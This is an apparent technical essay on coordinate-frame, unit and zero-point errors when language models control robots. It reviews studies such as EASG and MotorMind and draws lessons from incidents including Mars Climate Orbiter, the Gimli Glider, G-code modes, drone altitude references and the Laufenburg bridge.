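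In the prompt's example, a direction of (+0.40, −0.10, +0.91) and a distance of 6 move the gripper 2.4 cm across the gap between its fingers, 0.6 cm in the negative y direction and 5.5 cm forward along the fingers, all relative to its current position. The gripper opening, given in the same line, is an absolute value from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and the prompt includes a note that it is not a change. Software then rotates the motion into the base frame and works out the joint angles.

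The researchers tested Qwen-3.8-27B, an open model, on a real arm with no robot training. They ran 30 trials of each of six tasks. The model closed a laptop every time, grasped a cucumber and pushed a drawer shut in 93% of trials, picked up a block in 90%, put a banana on a plate in 67% and folded a towel in 33%. The average was 79.4%. Ordinary VLAs needed about 30 demonstrations per task to match it. Then the researchers changed parts of the setup:

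| Change | Average success |
|---|---|
| none | 79.4% |
| no drawn tool frame | 0% |
| no measured distance, and a z arrow of fixed length | 0% |
| no memory of earlier steps | 64.4% |
| no reasoning before answering | 11.7% |

Each of the two zeros covers 180 trials. The frame test, described in the paper's appendix, replaced the frame in which the model expressed its motions with either the robot's base frame or the wrist camera's frame, and the paper gives one figure for both. The zeros therefore do not show that a model with no frame fails completely.

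The base-frame failure is easy to understand, because the wrist camera turns with the gripper and the base axes point in a new direction in the picture after every turn. The camera-frame failure is harder to explain. A camera bolted to the wrist is fixed relative to the gripper, so its axes differ from the tool's by a constant rotation. That should make motions somewhat inaccurate, but it doesn't obviously explain why successes at closing a laptop fell from 30 out of 30 to none. Perhaps the change of frame also disrupted something else, such as the match between the measured distance, which runs along the fingers, and the axes in which the model had to answer. Separate results for the two frames would help settle this.

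In the last row of the table, the model was given both the frame and the distance, but it still failed nearly nine times in ten when it could not reason first. The tests of named viewpoints also showed that a model told which frame to use may still be unable to use it.

A frame attached to the gripper carries over well between robots. Yi and colleagues used demonstrations from one arm to train the model further on six harder tasks, including opening a laptop and hanging a cup on a peg, which it generally could not do before. They then moved the model to another arm with different joints and the same gripper. It succeeded 63.9% of the time on the original arm and 62.2% on the new one.

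None of EASG's tasks use "left" or "right." An instruction like "Move the cup 10 cm to the left" would be awkward for EASG to handle because the gripper's axes turn with the wrist, so the speaker's left might be +x now and −y after a quarter turn. The prompt also tells the model not to take its axes from the overview picture, which is the most likely to show where the speaker is. The model would therefore have to find the speaker's left in one picture and express it in the axes drawn on another.

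### One frame for the words and another for the motion

MotorMind handles that conversion explicitly. In this system, a VLM plans a task, proposes short motions such as "move left" by some number of millimetres, and checks the results. A separate test of how well models make such decisions defines two frames in its prompt. Unless the instruction says otherwise, "left" and "right" in the instruction mean the left and right of the picture from a fixed external camera. In the model's answer, they mean directions in the robot's base frame, where left is +y. The prompt includes a warning that a target on the right of the picture may not require the action "right".

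If the camera faces the robot across a table, the right of the picture is the robot's left. When the model is asked to fetch the bowl on the right of the plate, it should pick the bowl on the right of the picture. If the gripper starts level with the plate, the model should then answer "left", because the gripper has to move to the robot's left.

This written default works for a user who sits beside the camera or views its image on a screen, but it reverses left and right for a user on the robot's side of the table.

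The test has 240 questions taken from simulated demonstrations. A coding agent drafted the questions and a human expert reviewed them. Eighty ask for the next action, 80 ask whether the last change made progress, and 80 ask whether a step is complete. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models and breaks down the next-action results by the kind of action required.

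| Model | Next action | Progress | Completion | Shifts (48) | Turns (19) | Gripper (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 15.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 46.2 |

Every model scored lowest on choosing the next action, the only part in which the answer has to be in the base frame. This does not show that frames are the cause, because the action questions also have more possible answers. They have fourteen (six shifts, six turns, and opening or closing the gripper), so guessing would score about 7%, compared with 50% on the progress and completion questions, which have two. Relative to guessing, GPT-6 Astra's 60% on the action questions is arguably its best result.

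A wrong action can also have many causes. The model may have picked the wrong bowl, misjudged how close the gripper was, or chosen to descend when the answer key required a turn first. The key accepts only one action, even where a person might consider two reasonable. Li and colleagues say the test does not show whether the way of expressing actions causes the errors.

The results by kind of action suggest that frames may not be GPT-6 Astra's main difficulty. Opening or closing a gripper involves no frame, so those questions should then have been clearly easier for it than shifts, but it got 8 of 13 right (62%), compared with 28 of 48 shifts (58%). Thirteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got none of the 19 turns right. It may not understand the rotation axes, or it may never answer with a turn.

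To isolate frame errors, researchers would have to ask the same question twice, changing only whether the answer should be in the base frame or the picture's frame. It would also help to count how many wrong shifts would have been correct in the picture's frame.

In the full MotorMind system, software does part of the frame conversion. When the system needs to locate a target, the VLM marks it in the camera images, and software combines the views into a position. The model then receives the remaining distance in the same base-frame words it uses for its actions. On a real arm, the system placed objects correctly in 95% of 120 trials, including 60 in which a person moved things during the task. This is good evidence for letting software do the conversion, but it doesn't show that the model can do it alone.

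### Frame mistakes in code that models write

When a language model writes a program for a robot, the frames are at least visible in the text. It is still hard to say how often models get them wrong, because studies of such systems mostly count completed tasks. *MotorMind*'s comparison included CaP-X, in which GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 5 write Python programs that call the robot's tools. CaP-X completed 3.3% of the unmodified simulated tasks at the first attempt and 13.3% after rounds of correction. Its failures could include reversed axes, bad grasps and misread images, but the paper does not separate them. The paper sorts MotorMind's own failures into errors such as choosing the wrong object or stopping too early, with no category for frame errors.

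The clearest case is still the reversed y axis in the stock prompt that *RHO* reprints. If we counted the resulting wrong motions as the model's errors, we would be blaming the model for a mistake in the prompt.

Checks on the form of a command do not catch frame errors. EASG can restrict a model's outputs to a format with the right fields, signs and decimal places, which raised a small trained model's success in simulation from 73% to 83%. But "+6.00" and "−6.00" are both valid in form wherever a sign is allowed. MotorMind returns malformed commands to the model for correction, but a command that says "left" instead of "right" is not malformed. Kate and colleagues' *PhysFrame* is closer to what is needed because it checks robot software for frame errors.

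Because interfaces such as Rao's prompt and *CodeActionBench* define their axes differently, a study of model-written code could give a model the same tasks under both conventions and record where each object ends up. An object that travels the right distance in the wrong direction points to a frame error, whereas one that ends up a few centimetres short suggests a problem with depth or grasping. The study would have to vary the starting positions, since a swapped axis can go unnoticed when a cup starts in the middle of a symmetrical table.

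## Units and scale

Unlike a frame error, which usually sends an object the right distance in the wrong direction, a unit error usually gets the direction right and the distance wrong by a constant factor. If a robot reads "10" as inches when the speaker meant centimetres, every move is 2.54 times the intended length. The robot can't detect the error from the number alone, because 10 is valid in either unit. In some well-documented cases from aviation and spaceflight, people and software passed on valid numbers and the receiver assumed the wrong unit.

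### Mars Climate Orbiter: thrust in pounds

Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998 and lost on arrival at Mars in September 1999. It used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft gradually built up momentum in the wheels, and small thrusters fired occasionally to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators had to know how strong the push was.

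NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how the data reached them:

1. After a firing, the spacecraft sent data about it to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file in pound-force seconds.
3. The navigators, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), read the file as newton-seconds, the unit that its written specification required.

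A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, for example, should have entered the navigators' model as 44.5 newton-seconds. It entered as 10, so the model included only about 22% of each impulse. The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation in metric units and got it right.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The solar panel was not symmetrical about the spacecraft's body, so sunlight kept twisting the spacecraft. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

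There were several chances to find the mistake. Format errors made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight. The navigators started using it in April 1999, and within about a week they could see that it understated the effect of the firings. They tried to resolve this by e-mail instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting problems. The spacecraft was also sending its own, correct figures for each change of speed, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. Dividing the spacecraft's figures by those from the ground program would have given about 4.45 every time, and a constant ratio is a strong sign of a unit error.

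The navigators could not easily see the error in their tracking data because the radio measurements (the Doppler shift) gave the spacecraft's speed along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line. Estimates from the Doppler data alone still consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the other estimates did, but nobody resolved the difference.

The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km. Over the next week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared one and did not carry it out. The navigators later corrected the impulse data and calculated that the spacecraft had come within 57 km of the surface.

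NASA's board named the unit error as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes, including inadequate testing of the ground software. SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reproduces a press release in which an official said "The problem here was not the error" and blamed NASA's systems engineering and checks for failing to detect it. The months of odd results support his view, since the wrong unit would have done little harm if somebody had investigated those results.

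### Air Canada 143: the wrong density

In July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel between Ottawa and Edmonton. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it without engine power on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone on board got out safely. Lockwood (1985) reconstructed the fuel calculation in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*.

Air Canada had recently begun to fly the 767, which measured fuel in kilograms, while most of the airline's fleet used pounds. Fuel trucks delivered in litres. The fuel gauges were blank before the flight left Montreal, so mechanics measured the depth of the fuel with sticks under the wings and used a table to convert the depths to 7,682 litres. The flight needed at least 22,300 kg. To convert litres to weight, the crew and mechanics used the fueller's figure of 1.77, which is roughly the weight of a litre of jet fuel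 in pounds, instead of about 0.8, its weight in kilograms.

| Step | What they calculated | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of one litre | 1.77 (pounds, taken as kg) | 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 0.805 kg |
| Weight of fuel in the tanks | 13,597 "kg" | 6,180 kg |
| Weight still needed | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| Fuel to add | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

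The crew ordered 5,000 litres, a quarter of the correct amount. The wrong density had entered the calculation twice, making both the fuel already on board and each litre to be added seem 2.2 times as heavy as it was.

After fuelling, the crew checked the load by measuring again and multiplying by 1.77 again. The tanks should have held about 12,682 litres by then, which gives 22,447, just above the 22,300 they wanted. This check would have come out right with any density, because the crew had divided by 1.77 to decide how much fuel to add and were now multiplying by the same number. In Ottawa, a mechanic reported 11,430 litres and the captain multiplied by 1.78, which gives about 20,300. The mechanic later testified that the captain had calculated over 20,000 "units of fuel". That number also matched what the crew expected.

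The fuellers and crew made matters worse by calling the density figure "specific gravity", which compares a liquid's density with that of water and therefore has no unit. The correct specific gravity, 0.80, was in the crew's flight manual. One of the Montreal mechanics suspected that he had to roughly halve his result to get kilograms, but he did not know the exact figure and left the calculation to the others. That morning in Edmonton, a different fueller and captain had done the conversion correctly for the same aircraft.

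Lockwood called it "simplistic and inaccurate" to explain the accident as a metric mix-up. The airline's rules did not allow the aircraft to leave with blank gauges. Air Canada had not made clear whose job the calculation was, and neither the mechanics nor the pilots had training in it. Still, according to the Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations* (1985), one of the airline's remedies was to change its charts so that nobody had to convert litres to kilograms by hand.

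### Korean Air Cargo 6316: metres heard as feet

In April 1999, a Korean Air cargo flight took off from Shanghai, where controllers gave altitudes in metres, but not always. The clearance reproduced by Aviation Safety Network includes both "flight level two niner zero", which is in hundreds of feet, and an initial climb to "niner hundred meters". After take-off, a controller cleared the aircraft to climb to 1,500 metres (about 4,900 feet), but the first officer told the captain 1,500 feet.

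The aircraft suddenly began a rapid descent at about 4,500 feet, which was 400 feet below the altitude the controller had given but 3,000 feet above the one the captain had in mind. It hit the ground 16 seconds later, killing the three crew members and five people on the ground. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary, investigators concluded that the crash was probably caused by the first officer relaying the altitude wrongly and the crew overreacting with abrupt control inputs. The unit error gave the crew a reason to descend, but they could have descended gently.

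### Shuttle flight STS-51-G: feet read as nautical miles

In June 1985, the crew of the space shuttle Discovery had to turn a window towards a laser on a mountain in Hawaii so that a reflector in the window could send the beam back. On the first attempt, the shuttle faced the wrong way. NASA explained that ground staff had supplied a figure in feet, which the crew entered correctly, but the guidance system used nautical miles (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

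The laser stood about 9,000 feet (2.7 km) above sea level. Nine thousand nautical miles is about 16,700 km, far above the shuttle's orbit at about 350 km. The software would therefore have placed the laser above the shuttle, so a window meant to face down towards Hawaii turned away from the Earth. This is an exception to the usual pattern because a wrong length produced a wrong direction.

NASA's *STS 51-G National Space Transportation Systems Program Mission Report* (1985) attributes the experiment's initial failure to two errors in the data for the crew's plan but does not identify them. One was presumably the unit. The crew successfully repeated the experiment two days later.

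### Plausible errors and absurd ones

| Case | Intended unit | Unit assumed | Actual quantity compared with the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | pound-force seconds | newton-seconds | 4.45 times as large |
| Air Canada 143 | pounds | kilograms | 2.2 times smaller |
| Korean Air Cargo 6316 | metres | feet | 3.28 times as large |
| STS-51-G | feet | nautical miles | 6,076 times smaller |

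In the first two rows, the "intended unit" is the one that matched the number, whatever the people or documents called for.

In all four cases, a person or system received a number, assumed its unit and had no reason to reject the value. The largest error did the least damage, partly because a failed laser test is easy to repeat. It would also have been the easiest to catch. No place on Earth is 9,000 nautical miles above sea level, so even a crude limit on the input would have stopped it. The fuel error was more dangerous because 22,447 was the sort of number the crew wanted.

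Robots make the same mix of absurd and plausible errors. Suppose somebody asks a table-top arm to move a cup 10 cm. If the model passes 10 to a function that expects metres, the result is a command to move 10 metres, which the arm cannot do and its software should reject. If the model mistakes centimetres for inches, the cup moves 25.4 cm, which is well within reach, so nothing stops it. A VLA that converts its outputs with another robot's statistics can also make plausible moves of the wrong size.

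An absurd unit error in an angle can look plausible once software removes the full turns. Suppose a program sends 90, meaning degrees, to a joint that expects radians. Ninety radians is fourteen full turns plus about 117 degrees. Software that rejects large angles would catch the mistake, but software that removes full turns would rotate the joint to about 117 degrees without warning.

The Korean Air case differs from the others because the instruction was spoken. The controller's clearance included the unit, but the unit was lost when one person repeated the clearance to another. The first officer could have read the altitude back with its unit, and the captain could have asked the controller, but they had only a few minutes to do so. With Mars Climate Orbiter, the unit was in a specification and the numbers were in a separate file. The program repeated the mistake after every thruster firing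 for months, which gave the navigators far more time to find it but let the error accumulate.

A model that turns spoken commands into robot movements can misunderstand "ten inches", or it can understand the phrase correctly and then write 10 into a field that expects metres. A record of the words alone would not reveal the second mistake. A developer would need to see the quantity and its unit at each step between the words and the motor.

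### Which units language models choose

*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested which units language models use when a question does not name one. The researchers gave seven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, questions about national income, food prices and distances between cities.

The models' default unit depended on the subject of the question. They always gave food prices per kilogram for countries that use kilograms and per pound for the United States. They always gave distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan in kilometres. For distances in the United States, they used miles 73% of the time and kilometres 27%. For national income, they used US dollars 80% of the time.

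Choosing default units by subject works well for facts about places, but it is less helpful for a cup on a table, which isn't tied to any country's units. The American distances also suggest that a model may not have one stable default, even for questions of the same kind.

The researchers then named a unit in each question and measured how far the answer was from the truth. The score is

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|answer − truth| / truth, 1))

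A model whose answers are off by 24% on average scores 76, and any answer off by 100% or more scores 0. If a question asks for the price of a pound of rice and the model gives the price of a kilogram, its answer is about 120% too high and scores 0, the same as a wild guess. The score therefore does not separate errors caused by units from errors caused by not knowing the price.

The next table covers the large models (at least 70 billion parameters). The scores for other units are calculated from the percentage changes that Bui and colleagues report. "Step by step" means the prompt asked the model to explain before answering. The cost is the extra spending compared with a direct answer.

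| Question | Default unit | Score in default unit | Other units, direct answer | Other units, step by step | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food prices, kilogram countries | kilogram | 54 | 22 | 50 | 206% |
| Food prices, United States | pound | 76 | 53 | 69 | 187% |
| Distances, kilometre countries | kilometre | 73 | 31 | 70 | 210% |
| Distances, United States | mile | 92 | 25 | 86 | 185% |

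Reasoning recovered most of the loss but roughly tripled the cost, because the models wrote out the fact in the default unit and then converted it. The smaller models recovered much less. On American distances, they scored 74% below their default-unit score when they answered directly and 50% below it when they reasoned first.

The averages make common units look harder than they are, because the "other units" include ones that models rarely encounter, such as the Thai wa, the Chinese li and the South African Cape foot. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the large models, lost only 4 points when asked for distances in miles for countries that use kilometres. But its score fell from 57 to 29 when asked for food prices per pound instead of per kilogram, so familiar units can also cause large drops.

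Prompting in a language whose speakers use the unit did not solve the problem. With Chinese prompts, three of the models still scored 13 to 20 points lower in li than in kilometres for cities in countries that use kilometres. With Japanese prompts and the ken, a traditional unit of length, they scored 74 to 80 points lower.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A person would probably convert one of the lengths and then compare 110 with 120, but the paper found that this is a poor description of what small language models do.

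To measure how close two quantities are, the researchers used a logarithmic margin. If the numbers are r₁ and r₂ and the sizes of their units are s₁ and s₂,

margin = log(r₁/r₂) + log(s₁/s₂)

A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the first term is 1.96 and the second is −2, so the margin is −0.04. The terms almost cancel because 110 cm has the larger number but the smaller unit.

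The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero, but much less accurate when it was close to zero. Errors clustered where the number and the unit favored opposite answers with nearly equal strength. The models also tended to do worse when one quantity was metric and the other imperial, and the choice between "m" and "meter" affected accuracy somewhat.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer over the other. They fitted linear formulas to different sets of clues and measured how much of the variation in the model's preferences each formula explained. The results below are for the 4B Qwen3 base model and metric lengths. "Close pairs" have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

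| Clues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| margin between the two quantities | 69% | 2% |
| both quantities converted to one scale | 69% | 4% |
| only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The 2% is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers selected close pairs so that the margin would hardly vary, and it could therefore never explain much. The 76% is more telling. Both 110 cm and 130 cm have a larger number and a smaller unit than 1.2 m, but only 130 cm is longer. A model that used only those two clues would give the same answer in both comparisons and get one wrong.

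A good prediction does not prove that the model uses the clues, so the researchers also changed its internal activity. They took the part that seemed to carry the difference between the numbers in one question and the part that seemed to carry the difference between the units in another, then inserted both into a third. If the model uses these differences, its answer should change to match the new combination. The answer changed as expected more reliably than when the researchers swapped parts that represented the two converted quantities. Those swaps still worked better than chance, so the models seem to represent converted quantities to some extent. The researchers do not rule out other explanations, and they did not test models that reason before answering.

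Many of the comparisons that matter for a robot are close. A 30 cm box just fits on a shelf with 12 inches of clearance, because 12 inches is 30.5 cm. A model is unlikely to predict that the box would fit in a 12 mm gap, but the two clues don't help it decide between 30 cm and 31 cm. Ordinary code can convert both lengths to metres and compare them exactly.

### From written answers to physical moves

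Neither study had a model move anything. Bui and colleagues' scores come mostly from questions that require a model to recall a fact and then convert it. "Move the cup 10 inches" already states the distance, so the robot only has to multiply 10 by 0.0254 to get metres. The models in that study also date from 2024 or earlier, and a strong current model should get the multiplication right. The large drops in the table are therefore poor estimates of how often a robot would move an object the wrong distance.

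The results on default units do not transfer directly either. A model that answers "2,400 miles" has chosen a unit for its own number and stated it. When a person says "move it 10", the model has to work out which unit the person meant. It could prefer metric units in its own answers and still interpret an American carpenter's "10" as inches, or the other way round. Bui and colleagues did not test this.

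The comparison results are closer to what a robot needs, at least when a model judges from the words alone whether something fits or whether a gap is wide enough. They apply best to small models that answer without reasoning, which a developer might choose so that the robot can act quickly. The step-by-step results suggest that reasoning would help larger models, but it would also make the robot slower and more expensive to run. Doing the arithmetic in code avoids most of that delay and expense.

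Written questions also don't test the last step, in which the model passes its answer to the robot's interface. A model can correctly state that 10 inches is 25.4 cm, earning full marks on a written test, and then pass 25.4 to a function that takes metres and should receive 0.254. NASA's investigators found the same kind of mistake between the ground software and the navigators.

A direct test would be inexpensive to run on a real arm or in simulation. The tester would ask the robot to move an object the same distance in centimetres, inches and millimetres, then have people who use different units instruct it with a bare number and ask them afterwards which unit they meant. Dividing the distance the object moved by the distance the person wanted would help identify the mistake. A ratio near 2.54 suggests that the robot read centimetres as inches, and a ratio near 0.39 suggests the reverse.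 The test needs several distances because a gripper that slips or stops early can produce one of these ratios by accident, but is unlikely to do so at both 2 cm and 20 cm.

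## Zero points and baselines

A robot can use the right unit and direction and still put something in the wrong place. Suppose a shelf hangs 15 cm above a desk. An incremental command to raise it by 20 cm puts it 35 cm above the desk, while an absolute command to raise it to 20 cm puts it 20 cm above the desk. People often leave out the "by" or "to" ("shelf up, 20"), and then the robot has to choose between the two interpretations.

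Software also has to convert the two kinds of number differently, which is easiest to see with temperature. The formula for converting a reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit is

F = 1.8 C + 32

Converting a Celsius reading to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so a reading of 5 °C is 41 °F. A room that gets 5 °C warmer gets 9 °F warmer, because the old and new readings both include the 32 and it cancels out of the difference. If a thermostat is at 20 °C (68 °F) and somebody asks for 5 °C more, the right setting is 77 °F. Running the 5 through the full formula adds 41 instead of 9, which sets the thermostat to 109 °F (43 °C). The opposite mistake is to leave out the 32 when converting a reading. A fridge that should be at 5 °C is then set to 9 °F (about −13 °C), which is cold enough to freeze milk.

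A percentage change in temperature can be ambiguous even when the units are converted correctly. Raising 20 °C by 10% gives 22 °C, but raising 68 °F, the same temperature, by 10% gives 74.8 °F, or nearly 24 °C. The answer depends on the scale because neither scale starts at absolute zero. Lengths don't have this problem, since a plank that is 10% longer in inches is also 10% longer in centimetres.

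A wrong zero point adds the same amount to every value. The error in Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data was a wrong unit, which instead multiplied every value by the same factor.

### One line of G-code, six destinations

Most computer-controlled machine tools take their instructions in a language called G-code. The line `G1 X10` moves the tool in a straight line, either to 10 on the X axis or by 10 along it, depending on settings that stay in force until another code replaces them. On a typical milling machine, `G90` selects absolute mode and `G91` incremental mode, while `G21` selects millimetres and `G20` inches. Codes from `G54` upwards select a work offset, which is the stored position of the zero point on the piece of metal.

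Suppose the tool is at 130 mm on the machine's own X scale, where the `G54` zero point is at 100 mm and the `G55` zero point is at 250 mm. The same line of G-code can then send the tool to six different places.

| Mode | Unit | Work offset | Tool ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | mm | `G54` | 110 mm |
| absolute | mm | `G55` | 260 mm |
| absolute | inch | `G54` | 354 mm |
| absolute | inch | `G55` | 504 mm |
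| incremental | mm | either | 140 mm |
| incremental | inch | either | 384 mm |

In the first row, the tool moves backwards. In incremental mode the work offset makes no difference.

A wrong mode can also go unnoticed for several lines. To cut a 10 mm square in incremental mode, a program might move X by 10, Y by 10, X by −10 and Y by −10. If the machine is in absolute mode and the tool starts at the zero point, the first two moves are the same, so an operator watching them would have no reason to stop the machine. The third move then goes to X = −10 instead of X = 0 and cuts a side 20 mm long instead of 10 mm.

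These settings also come from different people. A programmer normally puts the mode and unit at the top of the program, and if they are missing, the machine uses its start-up settings or those left by the last program. The program specifies which work offset to use, but an operator usually sets its value by measuring where the metal sits, so nobody can find a wrong value by reading the program.

Language models can write G-code from a description in words. *GLLM* (2025) fine-tuned open models to do this and added checks on the code's syntax and meaning. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote G-code for three-axis machines, interpreted it, and checked it for errors. GPT-4 produced more correct toolpaths than GPT-3.5, but was limited to simple operations such as drilling. Those models are several generations old,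 so the test is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

For newer models too, counting correct toolpaths would not show whether a program depends on the machine's starting settings. To draw a path from the code, a checker has to assume a mode, unit and offset wherever the program omits them. A program without `G90` would pass in a simulator that starts in absolute mode and then fail on a machine left in incremental mode. A more useful test would run each program from several starting settings.

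*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) argues that code with perfect syntax that matches the intended shape can still drive the tool into a clamp if somebody has changed the clamps or the size of the metal block. The paper therefore calls for a separate check after the model has written the code.

An agent can look up some of the hidden state. *Knowledge Graph Fusion* also describes ChatCNC, which connected language-model agents to live data from a three-axis machine. It was 93.3% accurate on questions that needed complex inference, such as tracking production. Reading the active mode and unit should be much easier, so an agent with such a connection doesn't need to guess them. The work offset is harder to confirm because the machine can report the stored number but not whether the metal is actually at that position.

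### Thirty metres above what?

A drone's altitude also needs a zero point, and the three usual choices are sea level, the take-off point and the ground directly below. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019), a survey of a common protocol for commanding drones, describes a waypoint message that contains latitude, longitude, altitude and the reference frame. In the survey's example, an operator in Riyadh sends an altitude of 10 m with the sea-level frame selected. The ground there is 620 m above sea level, so the drone may descend until it crashes. The survey recommends the "relative altitude" frame for flying 10 m above the ground.

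That advice is only safe on level ground. In MAVLink, relative altitude is measured from the drone's home position, normally its takeoff point. Suppose a drone takes off in Riyadh from ground at 620 m and heads for a mast 400 m away up a steady slope, where the ground is at 660 m. The operator says "fly there at 30 m".

| Zero point | Altitude above sea level at the mast | Height above the ground there |
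|---|---|---|
| ground below | 660 + 30 = 690 m | 30 m |
| take-off point | 620 + 30 = 650 m | −10 m |
| sea level | 30 m | −630 m |

If altitude is measured from the take-off point, the drone flies level at 650 m above sea level and hits the hillside after 300 m. If the slope ran down to 580 m instead, the drone would end up 70 m above the ground, which is safe but probably too far away to inspect anything. Software could easily reject the interpretation that measures altitude from sea level, but measuring from the take-off point works on flat ground, where people tend to try out a new drone.

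Satellite positioning adds another zero point. According to BKG's *D-A-CH-Geoid and European Alps Geoid*, a page by Germany's federal mapping agency, satellite heights are measured from an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. In Germany, sea level is 36 to 50 m above the ellipsoid. A drone there that treated uncorrected satellite heights as heights above sea level would fly too low by more than the 30 m in the operator's command.

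Some drones change zero points during a flight. The landmine-survey drone in *Under the Sand* (2021) could fly either by the manufacturer's altitude estimate or relative to the ground. The manufacturer's estimate fluctuated a lot, so following the ground was safer below 8 m. The software calculated height above ground from two altimeters and the change in the manufacturer's estimate. Using only the change removed any constant error in the estimate's zero point, but not drift. The altimeters gave wrong heights when the drone tilted steeply, and the radar altimeter, which measures over a wide cone, sometimes returned the wrong distance at high altitude. Near the ground the software gave the altimeters more weight, and the drone landed safely where the manufacturer's estimate alone might have led to a crash.

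There is less evidence about drones controlled by language models. The prompt in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) avoids part of the problem by allowing only relative commands, such as `move_forward` and `move_down`, and banning GPS coordinates. The researchers wrote their prompts with common failures in mind, so some models may well have wrongly sent coordinates, but the ban doesn't show how often.

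Relative commands also leave the zero point for altitude unsettled. The same prompt sets a minimum altitude of 1 m above the ground. If the altitude the model receives is measured from the take-off point, the model can't use it to check that limit on a slope and has to judge the height from the camera picture.

### The Laufenburg bridge

In 2003, builders joined the two halves of a new bridge over the Rhine between the German and Swiss towns of Laufenburg and found that they differed in height by 54 cm. Germany measures heights from the level of the North Sea at Amsterdam, and Switzerland from the Mediterranean at Marseille. At the time, the Swiss height of a point near Laufenburg was 27 cm greater than the German one. The engineers knew this and included a correction, but somebody gave it the wrong sign, which doubled the difference instead of removing it.

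For example, a point on the bridge at 300.00 m in German heights should be 300.27 m in Swiss heights. Subtracting the 27 cm instead of adding it gives 299.73 m, which makes the Swiss half 54 cm too low. If a Swiss height is converted to a German one with the wrong sign, the German half is 54 cm too high. In both cases the German half is above the Swiss one. This fits The Local's *The bridges of a meddlesome canton* (2010), which reports that builders had to lower the German side.

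The two halves were 54 cm apart, exactly twice the 27 cm difference between the zero points, which points to a correction made in the wrong direction. The Local instead reports that the Germans did not know the Swiss measured heights from the Mediterranean, but that mistake would have left a gap of only 27 cm.

National zero points can also change. BKG explains that the 27 cm difference applies to an older German height system, and that the difference near Laufenburg is now 31 cm. Swiss surveyors revised the height of their national reference point in 1902. According to swisstopo (2024), the Swiss mapping agency, civil engineers and builders were slow to adopt the new value, which often led to errors. Even within one country, then, "metres above sea level" is incomplete without the name of the height system. BKG's map of differences also states which country's heights to add each number to,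 the detail that went wrong at Laufenburg.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first test flight, without a crew, in December 2019. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, it was supposed to carry out manoeuvres at set times on a mission clock whose zero point was T-0, the designated moment of launch. The rocket sets the correct T-0 during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. NASA explained that, because of a coding error, Starliner copied the time from the rocket before the terminal count had begun.

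The capsule's software had the wrong start time for the flight, although its clock ran at the right rate and the manoeuvres were in the right order. After separation, the software therefore behaved as though the mission were at a different stage. The error kept the guidance software from calculating the burn that would have put the capsule into orbit as planned, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), and the test ended early.

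The clock fault lay in the handover between the rocket and the capsule, so it would not have been caught by testing the clock's speed or by testing the manoeuvres with a clock set by hand. The joint NASA and Boeing review team therefore asked for better end-to-end tests, with simulators close enough to the real flight system to expose such problems. After the clock failure, engineers also searched the software for other mistakes and corrected one in the sequence for separating the crew and service modules before it could do any harm.

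### The approach to Paris

On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 from Stockholm came within about 2 m of the ground near Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. The runway's usual radio guidance was out of service, so the crew flew an approach that relied on air pressure to determine the aircraft's height. A pressure altimeter needs a setting called QNH, which adjusts its zero point for the day's weather. The correct QNH was 1001 hectopascals, but air traffic control gave the crew 1011.

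BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024) describes the result. The extra 10 hectopascals made the altimeter read about 280 feet (85 m) too high, so the aircraft descended at the correct angle but about 280 feet below the correct path. The crew could see nothing outside because of heavy rain. They flew down to the lowest altitude allowed without seeing the runway, then started to climb away. By then the aircraft was 6 feet above the ground and still 0.9 nautical miles (1.7 km) short of the runway.

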